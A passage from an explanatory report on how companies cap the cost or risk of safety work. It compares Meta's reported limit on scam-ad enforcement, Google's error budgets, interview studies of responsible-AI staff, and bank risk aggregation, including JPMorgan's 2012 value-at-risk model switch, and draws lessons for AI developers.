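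The objection about the limit is plausible. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from prohibited ads by 2.8 percentage points in a year, almost 19 times the 0.15% limit. It must have expected other ads to replace most of that revenue, or been prepared to lose more than the limit allowed. But the manager in charge of the work called the figure a guardrail and told staff to be careful. A projection can work as a limit if people expect consequences for exceeding it, and Reuters did not report what would have happened to a team that did.

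The fall in user reports is weaker evidence. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes figures on how common scams are, and questions how much a fall in reports shows when Meta fails to act on so many valid ones. In 2023, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages, so some users may have stopped reporting them.

Courts may settle some of these disputes. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that it set up guardrails to block anti-scam work that cost too much (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta replied that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in the previous year and would fight the case, Legal Reader reported. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, its attorney general announced (Rhode Island Attorney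 General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The state wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Both suits draw on the documents that Reuters obtained, so they don't independently confirm the limit.

### Error budgets

Software engineers use a numerical limit that works in the opposite direction. At Google, product developers add features to services such as Gmail, and site reliability engineers keep those services running. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company largely judges developers on speed, and reliability engineers on reliability, so developers want to release new code quickly and reliability engineers have a reason to resist. Without an agreed measure, the outcome may depend on which group negotiates better.

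An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period. It equals 100% minus the service's reliability target, so a service with a 99.9% availability target has a budget of 0.1%. Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), that allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*.

Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes on day 3, leaving 13.2 minutes in the team's budget. On day 12, another faulty release causes a 15-minute outage, which brings the total to 45 minutes and exhausts the budget. If the team always counts the most recent 30 days, it has to stop releasing features until day 33, when the first outage drops out of the count.

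Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because its services rarely fail everywhere at once. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a hypothetical service that receives a million requests in four weeks and has an error budget of 1,000 failures. If the service exceeds that budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

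This policy gives each group a reason to care about the other's work. Developers who skip testing put their own next launch at risk. Reliability engineers have little reason to block a release while plenty of the budget remains, so the policy discourages false rejections as well as false approvals. Google treats the target as a maximum too, because extra reliability takes money and time away from new features. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $900, or 0.09% of its revenue.

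Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing code during a launch freeze, the unreleased changes build up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards.

| | Meta's reported revenue limit | Error budget |
|---|---|---|
| What counts towards it | Revenue lost through enforcement, including honest ads blocked by mistake | Failed requests or minutes of outage |
| Size | 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million in six months | 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days, for a 99.9% target |
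| What stops at the limit | Further enforcement | New releases, apart from urgent fixes |
| Who has to economise | The team that removes scams | The team that launches features |

If the number of scam ads doubled and Meta's limit stayed the same, the team could remove only half as large a share of them. By contrast, a service that began to fail twice as often would use up its error budget in half the time, and its developers would have to stop launching sooner.

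A limit on how much revenue safety enforcement can cost a company can be reasonable. Without one, an overzealous team could block thousands of honest businesses to catch a few fraudsters. An AI developer might likewise limit the share of legitimate requests that its safety filters refuse. Such limits are dangerous when the company doesn't also limit the harm it allows.

### Which harms a budget could suit

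Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, minor, easy to count and easy to repair, such as a chatbot failing to load or a shopping assistant quoting the wrong refund policy. A developer could allow one wrong quotation in every 1,000 and stop adding features to the assistant whenever it exceeded that rate.

Counting errors is not enough when some are much more serious than others. Google compares two faults in a contacts app. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Even if both affect the same number of requests, Google would consider shutting down the whole service while it fixed the leak. An AI company could follow the same principle by allowing a set number of slow answers but stopping at the first confirmed leak of a user's conversations.

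Scam ads fall in between, because they are common enough to count but can cost a person their savings. A budget could still be useful as an alarm. Meta tried something similar in 2023, when it stopped verifying new Chinese ad agencies because of the harm they caused. It lifted the freeze in 2024 to "unlock" revenue, then found that half of the $240 million a year from newly verified agencies came from ads that broke its rules. It restored the freeze late that year. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who used to lead Facebook's business integrity work, proposed a more regular version, in which Meta could drop partners whose violation rates stay above a set level. But Google's idea of using up the budget should not carry over to fraud, since a faster launch doesn't help someone who has lost money to a scam.

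A budget also fails if the team can improve the count without reducing the harm much. Japanese regulators were checking for fraud by searching Meta's public Ad Library, so Meta's staff identified popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone said this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, which is a benefit, but it cleaned up the regulators' search results far more thoroughly than the rest of the platform. If a budget had relied on those searches, Meta could have stayed within it while many other scams continued.

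Error budgets suit severe harms much less well. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per month of helping someone cause a catastrophe. In a typical month nothing happens, so the budget looks unspent and the developer has no reason to slow down. The first failure does irreversible damage. An error budget responds to failures that have already happened, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against severe harm before a dangerous model is released.

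Separate budgets for each team can also miss harms that arise from the combination of different teams' work, such as when one team gives another team's AI agent access to important systems. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety is a property of a whole system, including its staff and their incentives, drawing on research into disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so they can also happen when every team stays within its budget.

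## What responsible-AI staff say about how they are judged

Zvika Krieger said that Meta does not mainly evaluate its product teams on privacy. Researchers have asked similar questions of staff at many other companies, mostly people who try to make AI products fairer, safer or more private, which companies call "responsible AI" work. Most of the people who described this work had to persuade colleagues who could ignore them, so they were not in the position of a powerful reviewer who blocks good projects for fear of blame.

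### Who took part

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cover responsible-AI staff in general. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with red teamers in China, who attack AI models to find their flaws. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) covers product managers, who plan what a team builds and when it launches.

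| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, interviewed in late 2019 | Contacts, who recommended others | Roles, accountability for risk, what appraisal and pay reward |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of them machine-learning staff with no responsible-AI role | Messages to over 150 people, referrals, LinkedIn suggestions | Obstacles to the work, relations with colleagues, company structure |
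| Ren and colleagues | 17 people, five of them university researchers | Social networks such as WeChat, then referrals | Daily work, testing methods, relations with other departments, stress |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 product managers in the US, plus a survey of 303 people in product jobs | A call sent out by a large Californian technology company, then referrals; an online panel for the survey | What helps or hinders responsible use of generative AI |

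These samples are small, but their participants' main complaint is common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025, more than 120 of which report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The studies draw on similar people, since about 80% included Americans and only nine included anyone from Asia, so they do not amount to 120 independent confirmations.

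### Targets that leave the work out

Rakova and colleagues asked people what their company's appraisal and pay system was meant to encourage and what it actually encouraged. Interviewees most often said their employers judged them on work that generates revenue. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and one said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

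Ali and colleagues found that companies set "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and give each team targets that contribute to them. An intern they call James, who worked at a company that depended on user engagement, had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong. A company can measure lost engagement within days, but harm outside the platform may take years to appear and have several causes. Requiring proof of financial loss therefore favours leaving the product alone, even if nobody intends that.

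A target can also limit which risks people look for. At one Chinese social media company, a four-person team divided up a list of banned keywords and checked whether the company's comment-writing AI used them. A member told Ren and colleagues that the team's discussions never went beyond the list.

Some companies now reward responsible-AI work directly. Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI jobs had become more formal since 2023, and that some staff's performance indicators now include the quality of their documentation. This gives them a reason to write good records, but it could also draw their attention away from problems that the documents don't cover, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts for any measured task.

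### Launches, reorganisations and goodwill

Product managers usually control the time and money that responsible-AI staff need. For example, if a fairness check shows that a dataset is flawed, the product team may have to pay for a new one. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but that teams said they had no time before the launch. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but had to be careful not to ask too often.

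Because responsible-AI staff depend on goodwill, some work closely with sympathetic teams and give up on indifferent ones. Teams that already care about the problem may then get more scrutiny than teams with the riskiest products.

Companies reorganise to respond quickly to new priorities. This may suit product development, but an adviser without formal authority loses goodwill that took time to build and has to start again with each new set of colleagues. James, for example, had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what his predecessors had already tried.

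Late testing makes objections more disruptive, because a serious finding can then mean rebuilding the product. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it started just before public release. One tester said his boss had hinted that the "blue team", the defenders, should win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

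### When the risk becomes individual

Ali and colleagues call the result the "individualization of risk". An employee who objects may delay a launch, annoy colleagues whose help they need and miss a promotion. If the objection prevents an accident, the company gets the benefit, but it may never know that the employee deserves credit, because nothing went wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million loss, and that fixing it before launch would cost $1 million. If an employee's objection has a 20% chance of getting it fixed, the company's expected gain from the objection is 0.2 × (0.1 × 50 − 1), or $0.8 million. Objecting gives the employee a 25% chance of losing a promotion worth $40,000, an expected cost of $10,000, and no reward if the feature is fixed. The company's expected gain is 80 times the employee's expected cost, so it could compensate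 the employee and still come out ahead. Unless it does, an employee who thought only about their career would keep quiet.

Many people object anyway and end up somewhat worse off for it. Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to be the one to notice a problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He said companies pressure people in that position to stop a product, or at least deliver the bad news, when they are often too junior to make the decision. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups and mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Ayesha observed that people from these groups are often the most committed to the work, so they may have the most occasions to object.

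Companies can reduce the career harm that comes from raising concerns. Kroll and colleagues suggest giving "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for faults, a reason to keep doing so. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January that protects employees' right to raise concerns, including about AI safety. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic had released its own policy, objected that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. This criticism may not apply to the revised policy. Even a channel that prevented all retaliation would not help someone whose manager gives the next promotion to a colleague who launched more.

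### Advisers and reviewers with a veto

The same cautious person could make opposite mistakes in different jobs. The table compares someone whose approval a project needs with someone whose advice the product team can ignore.

| | Reviewer with a veto | Adviser without one |
|---|---|---|
| If they agree and the product fails | They share the blame | Others usually made the decision |
| If they object | The project stops, and few people notice the lost gain | The project may go ahead anyway, and colleagues may resent them |
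| Error their incentives encourage | False rejection | False approval |

Most of the responsible-AI staff in these studies were closer to the adviser. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a mandatory impact assessment at the start of development, after which a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Most described no such process, and some noted that privacy and security staff already had formal checks. Rakova and colleagues heard of a few internal review boards. Deng and colleagues conclude that such boards are still relatively rare and often lack clear authority. The career concerns that made Thaler's division heads refuse good investments may therefore make these advisers too quiet.

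Rakova and colleagues discussed their early findings with 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference. Several groups wanted employees, internal committees, investors and board members all to be able to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. This would protect an unpopular objection, but in Sah and Stiglitz's model every extra veto also blocks more acceptable projects. The groups were mainly concerned with whether a company should build a system at all, and a veto is better suited to that decision than to decisions about every small feature.

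### Why product teams find review frustrating

Product staff have good reasons to complain about some reviews. Jae, a product manager in Smith and colleagues' study, wanted a promotion and had to launch a product to get one. Jae thought it was a disaster for a company to block launches without telling people how to proceed. But Jae also found it frightening that companies were releasing so much AI without tracking or auditing it. This is an argument for reviews that explain what would have to change, rather than for having no reviews.

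Responsible-AI staff could not always tell engineers what standard they had to meet. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether the required score was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. The question was reasonable, because a team can't plan a launch around a criterion that nobody has set. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like, while 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. Respondents could choose several problems, but the result suggests that changing bonuses without clarifying the rules would leave much of the problem unsolved.

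Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews, and argued, correctly, that small teams can't audit every product. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

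Gabriel, a responsible-AI worker, conceded that teams might be annoyed when reviewers suggest major changes very late, but he thought involving reviewers early would prevent most of the anger.

### Everyone thinks someone else decides

Responsible-AI staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power. Product managers told Smith and colleagues that they were "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers", meaning they upheld standards set by more senior managers. One of them, Peter, trusted that his colleagues had already approved the AI tools he was using. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Their answers are consistent with Peter's account, but even if the six were a random sample, the true share of product managers who had heard of such a team could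 be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

A risk can end up with no one responsible for it when two teams each assume the other is checking. Suppose a team finds 80% of serious flaws when it looks for them. If two teams each look only half the time, each finds 40%, and together they find 1 − 0.6², or 64%, if their checks are independent. One team that knew it was responsible would find 80%.

Clear policies may help, though the survey evidence is weaker than it first appears. Smith and colleagues report that some responsible practices are up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions. That figure compares the odds, not the probabilities, of adversarial testing at companies with and without a generative-AI policy. If 5% of respondents at companies without a policy did such testing, fourteen times the odds would mean about 42% at companies with one, or roughly eight and a half times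 as many. The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company could introduce both at once. The survey also relied on respondents' descriptions of their own behaviour, and Google funded the research.

### What interviews can and can't establish

People who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues contacted six times as many people as they interviewed, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people they didn't interview could have had worse experiences or little to complain about. Recruiting through referrals also tends to reach people who know and agree with one another.

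Interviewees are better placed to notice false approvals than false rejections. An adviser remembers a warning that a product team ignored, but may never hear about a harmless project that a team abandoned for fear of review. The shortage of stories about false rejections is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Senior leaders may also have understood a risk and accepted it, so an ignored warning is not necessarily a false approval. Many complaints in these studies are about a lack of support from senior leaders, which may reflect the company's risk appetite rather than a conflict between its divisions. Reports that teams didn't know about each other, or assumed that someone else had checked, are stronger evidence of a divisional problem.

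Most of this research is also about fairness, transparency and privacy in older kinds of AI, not about catastrophic risk. Fairness problems are common enough to measure in ordinary use, unlike catastrophes that have not happened. The most advanced developers have given some reviewers a formal role that most of these interviewees lacked, although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only make recommendations. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

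Newer research has begun to cover those companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with at least eleven of their current or former research scientists, and questions about deployment decisions. But its main subject is whether AI will automate AI research, and these interviewees were not safety reviewers. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has developed a survey with Coventry University on how leading developers manage risk and handle concerns. AIWI does not plan to compare companies.

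Better access may not produce frank answers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that confidentiality agreements may lead employees to censor themselves with outsiders. It also cites research on how groups can behave dishonestly when members share a reward, such as a rise in the company's value after a launch. It recommends private, credibly anonymous interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers.

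## How banks add up risk across trading desks

When two teams at an AI company each assume the other has checked for a flaw, nobody may know the full risk. Large banks have the same problem. Their trading desks, each of which buys and sells one kind of asset, can all stay within their limits while the bank as a whole stands to lose more than its leaders would accept. Banks have spent decades building systems to add up these risks, so they provide the longest test of aggregated risk reporting.

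### Value at risk

Banks usually measure a trading desk's risk by its value at risk, the loss the desk is expected not to exceed on a chosen share of days. If a desk's one-day value at risk is $100 million at the 95% level, it is expected to lose more than that on one trading day in 20, or 12 to 13 days a year.

Banks often calculate a desk's value at risk from the price changes on each of the last 500 trading days. An analyst works out how much the desk's present holdings would have gained or lost on each of those days and ranks the results. The 25th worst loss is roughly the 95% value at risk. Management then sets a limit for each desk and another for the whole bank.

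The bank can't simply add the desks' figures together, because their worst days may not coincide. If two desks have values at risk of *a* and *b*, and their results have a correlation of ρ, the combined figure is

√(*a*² + *b*² + 2ρ*ab*),

provided that the results follow a bell curve centred on zero. The table applies the formula to two desks at $100 million each, in a bank with an overall limit of $150 million.

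| Correlation between the desks | Combined value at risk | Within the bank's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (losses on one tend to come with gains on the other) | $100 million | Yes |
| 0 (unrelated) | $141 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | $173 million | No |
| 1 (they move together) | $200 million | No |

A manager who looked only at the second desk would see $100 million of risk in every row. But in the first row, that desk adds nothing to the bank's total, so refusing to let it trade could be a false rejection. In the last row, both desks stay within their own limits of $100 million, yet together they exceed the bank's limit by $50 million. The reasoning is the same as for pooling Thaler's investment projects, except that a bank repeats the calculation every day.

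The total depends heavily on the correlation, ρ, which the bank has to estimate from past results. In this example, any correlation above 0.125 would break the limit. Correlations tend to rise in a crisis because investors sell many kinds of asset at once. A bank that reports $141 million in a calm month may therefore be exposed to $200 million or more.

Value at risk also doesn't measure how large the losses are beyond the cut-off. Suppose a desk sells insurance against market crashes, earning $10 million on 96% of days and losing $200 million on the other 4%. Its 95% value at risk shows no loss, because it loses money on fewer than one day in 20. If the bank has two such desks and their results are independent, at least one has a bad day 7.8% of the time. The bank's true 95% value at risk is then $190 million (one desk's loss minus the other's gain), but putting two zeros into the formula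 gives zero.

A different metric, expected shortfall, avoids this problem by averaging the results on the worst 5% of days, and would show a risk of $158 million for each desk. The choice of metric matters even more for severe harms from AI, which would happen much less often than one day in 20.

### JPMorgan Chase's new model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The losses came from the unit's Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of contracts whose value depended on how likely companies were to pay their debts.

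In December 2011, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief financial officer had told the unit to shrink the portfolio to reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that determines how much capital a bank must hold against losses. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale A* (Metrick and Ikeda, 2019), the traders also had to keep the cost of the reduction low and preserve the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. Simply selling the positions would have reduced risk-weighted assets but undermined the other two aims.

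The traders instead added new positions to balance the old ones. According to a bank document in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. These figures are the contracts' face value, not the amount the bank could lose, but Dimon had asked for a reduction.

According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), the unit exceeded its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row in January 2012. The whole bank also exceeded its limit, and an internal email traced the increase to the credit portfolio. The bank had therefore identified the right unit through aggregated risk reporting more than two months before newspapers wrote about its trades on 6 April. Under the bank's rules, a unit over its limit had to start cutting its exposure immediately, unless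 everyone involved in setting the limit granted a one-off exception.

However, the unit was also waiting for approval of a new value-at-risk model. One email recommended keeping up "the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the group that checked such models. Another estimated that the new model would lower the unit's value-at-risk from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and concluded that "limit issues should therefore cease". The bank switched models on 30 January, and the unit's risk appeared to fall by half.

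JPMorgan soon discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly, and went back to the old one. Among other mistakes, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made market movements look half as large as they were.

The portfolio's losses grew during the spring. An email of 20 March listed losses of $275 million for the year so far, with a warning that the true figure could be $600 million to $800 million worse. On 10 April, the unit first estimated that day's loss at $5.7 million, then raised the estimate to $394.7 million. It could not exit its positions quickly, because selling just one of them would have taken 10 to 15 days of the market's entire usual trading volume.

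The bank could afford the loss. It made a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), filed with the US securities regulator. But its board called the losses "a serious mistake" and halved Dimon's pay to $11.5 million. An earlier presentation, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), described the unit's judgement, execution and reporting of problems to senior managers as poor. By the bank's own standards, then, letting the portfolio grow was a false approval. Its leaders had wanted a smaller portfolio and would hardly have accepted a larger one if they had understood its risks.

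### How a unit can change its own risk metric

A unit that exceeds its limit can reduce its risk or change how the bank measures it. Suppose the limit is $100 million. If the unit's measured risk is $115 million, it would have to cut its risk by 13%, perhaps by selling at a bad price. If a new model measures the risk of the same holdings at $76 million, the unit doesn't have to sell anything and could increase its risk by 32% before reaching the limit.

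JPMorgan's unit took a similar approach to risk-weighted assets. It calculated $20.9 billion for the portfolio on 16 January, while the bank's quantitative research team had put the December average at $40.3 billion. An internal email in March read, "We need to win on the methodology and then the diversification." Diversification corresponds to ρ in the formula for two desks, so the unit hoped to negotiate both its own risk figure and how much of that risk the rest of the bank would offset.

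The unit also had some control over its reported profits, because traders have to estimate the value of contracts without a single clear price. According to emails from April 2012, the traders had valued the portfolio at the most favourable levels. The unit's figures for risk, capital and profit would all have reassured a senior manager who relied on them, but all three depended on the same people.

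A unit may have good reason to replace a model. The old model may have exaggerated the risk, and one email argued that the replacement explained changes in the figure much better. But people search harder for faults in a model when they dislike its result. Suppose a unit can choose among three unbiased models, each with a typical error of 20%, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If it always chooses the model with the lowest result, it will underestimate its risk by about 17% on average.

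A bank can protect itself by adjusting the risk limit when it changes the metric. If the new model puts the risk of the same holdings at $76 million instead of $115 million, a limit of $100 million should become $66 million. The unit would still be over its limit, and the bank's leadership could decide separately whether to allow more risk. An AI developer that replaces a safety test could run the old and new tests on the same model before deciding what score to require on the new one. Someone other than the team waiting to launch should choose the test.

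JPMorgan's remedies went partly in this direction. It tightened its control of models, and its board's risk committee was to receive more systematic reports on model approvals, important limits and what happened after a unit broke one. These changes are sensible, but the filing gives no evidence of how well they worked.

### BCBS 239 and the problem of collecting the data

A bank has to find its risks before it can add them up, and some banks failed to find all of theirs before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In a speech quoted in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, explained that senior managers at some firms had not realised how much their firms depended on American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The managers knew about the mortgages on their firms' own books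 but had overlooked others held by separate investment vehicles, by trading partners and inside complicated securities.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, responded in January 2013 with a set of principles called BCBS 239. These require a bank to collect accurate and complete data on all its important risks, from every business line, legal entity and region, using largely automated systems. The bank must be able to collect this data quickly in a crisis and answer unexpected questions, such as how much it would lose if a particular country defaulted. Its board and senior managers must oversee the system and receive reports they can act on.

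The largest banks had until 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles for aggregating risk data, according to the Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013). A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee Second Progress Report on Adoption of Principles* (2015) reports that in January 2015, 14 of 31 banks expected to miss the deadline. After the deadline, supervisors found only one bank that complied fully, A-Team Insight reported. At the end of 2018, every bank still had work to do, according to the Basel Committee (2020).

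The Basel Committee reported in November 2023 that two of the 31 banks it assessed in 2022 complied with all the principles for effective risk data aggregation (Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023)). It said that all banks, including these two, needed more work to reach or maintain full compliance (Basel Committee, 2023).

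The count of two out of 31 may make the banks look worse than they are, because failing a single principle keeps a bank from complying fully. Eleven of the principles apply to banks rather than supervisors. If each bank had a 78% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, only about two of the 31 would meet them all. The low count shows that complete data is hard to achieve, even for rich companies with a legal deadline, but the other 29 banks may still have had a useful view of their risks.

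JPMorgan already had a firm-wide risk figure and knew which unit had pushed it up, so better data would not have solved its main problem. If a flawed model then halves that unit's reported risk, even a perfect data system will produce the wrong total.

AI developers could learn from the inventory that BCBS 239 requires. A list of every product that uses a given model or safety filter would show the kind of shared exposure that Bernanke described, even if nobody could measure the danger. AI developers' company-wide reports are much newer than those of banks, and no comparable series of official assessments exists for them.

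### Do powerful risk officers make banks safer?

A bank also needs someone with the authority to act on the total. Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks with stronger risk departments took fewer dangerous risks. They studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The Risk Management Index, which is based on annual reports and other filings, measures how important each bank's risk department was and how well the board oversaw risk from 1994 to 2009. It takes into account whether a bank had an officer in charge of risk across the whole company and how senior that officer was. A bank whose chief risk officer had little power would therefore score lower than one whose risk officer was among its best-paid executives.

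Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a bank with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

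Banks with a higher index had higher profits, especially in the crisis, which suggests that powerful risk officers weren't mainly making false rejections by blocking good business. Outside the crisis years, the index had no clear connection with share returns, so the study gives no evidence that strong risk control normally lowers shareholders' returns or raises them much.

It is harder to show that the risk officers caused these results. A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so its caution could explain both. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that had high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments over the next eleven years, and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests a lasting difference in culture more than a response to losses.

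To deal with the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between banks. A bank might still become more cautious after a bad year and change its lending and its risk department at the same time. They concluded from further statistical tests that such changes in attitude could not explain the whole relationship, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The study is therefore good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers tend to be safer, and moderate evidence that the officers make them safer.

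Two related studies had similar results. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. *Risk governance* found that American banks performed better after their boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite. It also linked those practices to tail risk. These results are also correlations, but they suggest that an AI company's claim to have independent safety reviewers means little unless it also discloses their rank, pay and powers, which companies rarely do.

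### Three lines of defence

Many banks organise their risk control in three "lines of defence". The first line is the business unit, which takes risks and must manage them. The second is a separate risk or compliance department, which sets limits and challenges the business unit. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two for the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the model in a 2013 paper and updated it in 2020.

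*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI developers adopt the same structure. Research and product teams would be the first line, a risk function the second and internal audit the third. Schuett expected this to reveal risks that no team was covering, make existing safety work more effective and help the board oversee management. The first benefit is the most relevant to the responsible-AI staff who assumed that someone else had checked, because the structure requires a company to name who is responsible for each check.

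The JPMorgan case is an obvious objection, since the bank had all three lines. Its investment unit had a head of market risk, a separate group validated models, and internal auditors had reported on the unit's credit trading. Afterwards the board told management to clarify the standing and independence of the bank's risk staff. It also wanted internal audit to add staff with risk expertise and examine the risk department more systematically. The second line can fail if its members depend on the business unit for information or promotion, and the third line can miss this if it checks only whether staff followed procedure.

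Pay is part of the problem. JPMorgan's stated principles already had risk and control staff advise on employees' pay, yet the losses still happened. The board later gave its risk committee a say in hiring, firing and paying the chief risk officer. This is a stronger protection because the officer depends less on the executives whose plans he or she may have to oppose.

The lines are also harder to separate at an AI developer. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building the product, which is first-line work. If the same researcher then judges whether the refusals are good enough, the second line is no longer separate from the first. Strict separation would prevent this but might leave the judgement to people who understand the model less well. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) notes that few companies will have the expertise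 to create an AI risk management system on their own. Dividing scarce experts among three departments would make the shortage worse.

Another objection is that risk officers who fear blame may reject worthwhile projects, as Thaler's division heads did. The three-lines model assigns responsibility for controlling risk, but not for checking whether the second line has become too cautious. A company could have internal audit check for this by examining a sample of rejected projects as well as approved ones.

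Some critics think the model needs a fourth line. Arndorfer and Minto, whom Schuett cites, proposed adding external auditors and government supervisors as that line for financial institutions. More internal checks may not help much if all three internal lines report to a chief executive who badly wants a launch.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks can test their risk metrics against a long record of losses. If a desk's 95% value at risk is accurate, losses should exceed it on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on 30 days, the model is almost certainly wrong, because an accurate model would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of that many, assuming the days are independent. Even with this data, JPMorgan used a faulty model in early 2012, while its traders were building up positions that lost the bank about $6 billion.

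AI developers can test for common failures in a similar way, for instance by counting how often a shopping assistant quotes the wrong price, but they can't test for catastrophes this way. Suppose a company estimates that its models have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Using only its own safety record, it would need about 3,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the true risk was no higher. Its models would change many times within a few years, so the record would soon describe systems no longer in use.

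Banks also measure most of their risks in money. If an oil desk and a bond desk each report a possible loss of $100 million, the bank only has to work out how the losses are related. An AI developer has no obvious way to add a 91.5% refusal rate on hacking requests to the number of users who become dependent on a chatbot. It could convert both into dollars, but someone would have to decide how much each harm is worth, and might count only the cost to the company, as Meta did when it ranked the risk from scams.

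Finally, banks have supervisors who can inspect them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had an examiner in charge of overseeing JPMorgan. Inspection didn't prevent the losses, and it was in May 2012, a month after the newspaper reports, that the regulator's staff mocked the bank's explanation of its trades in an email as "make believe voodoo magic". But in January 2013, the regulator and the Federal Reserve formally ordered the bank to fix its controls. Outside reviewers of AI developers have mostly worked by invitation. Anthropic, for example, chooses who reviews its Risk Reports. Such reviewers can criticise a company's risk total, but they can't order the company to calculate it differently.

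## How capability thresholds steered work at Anthropic

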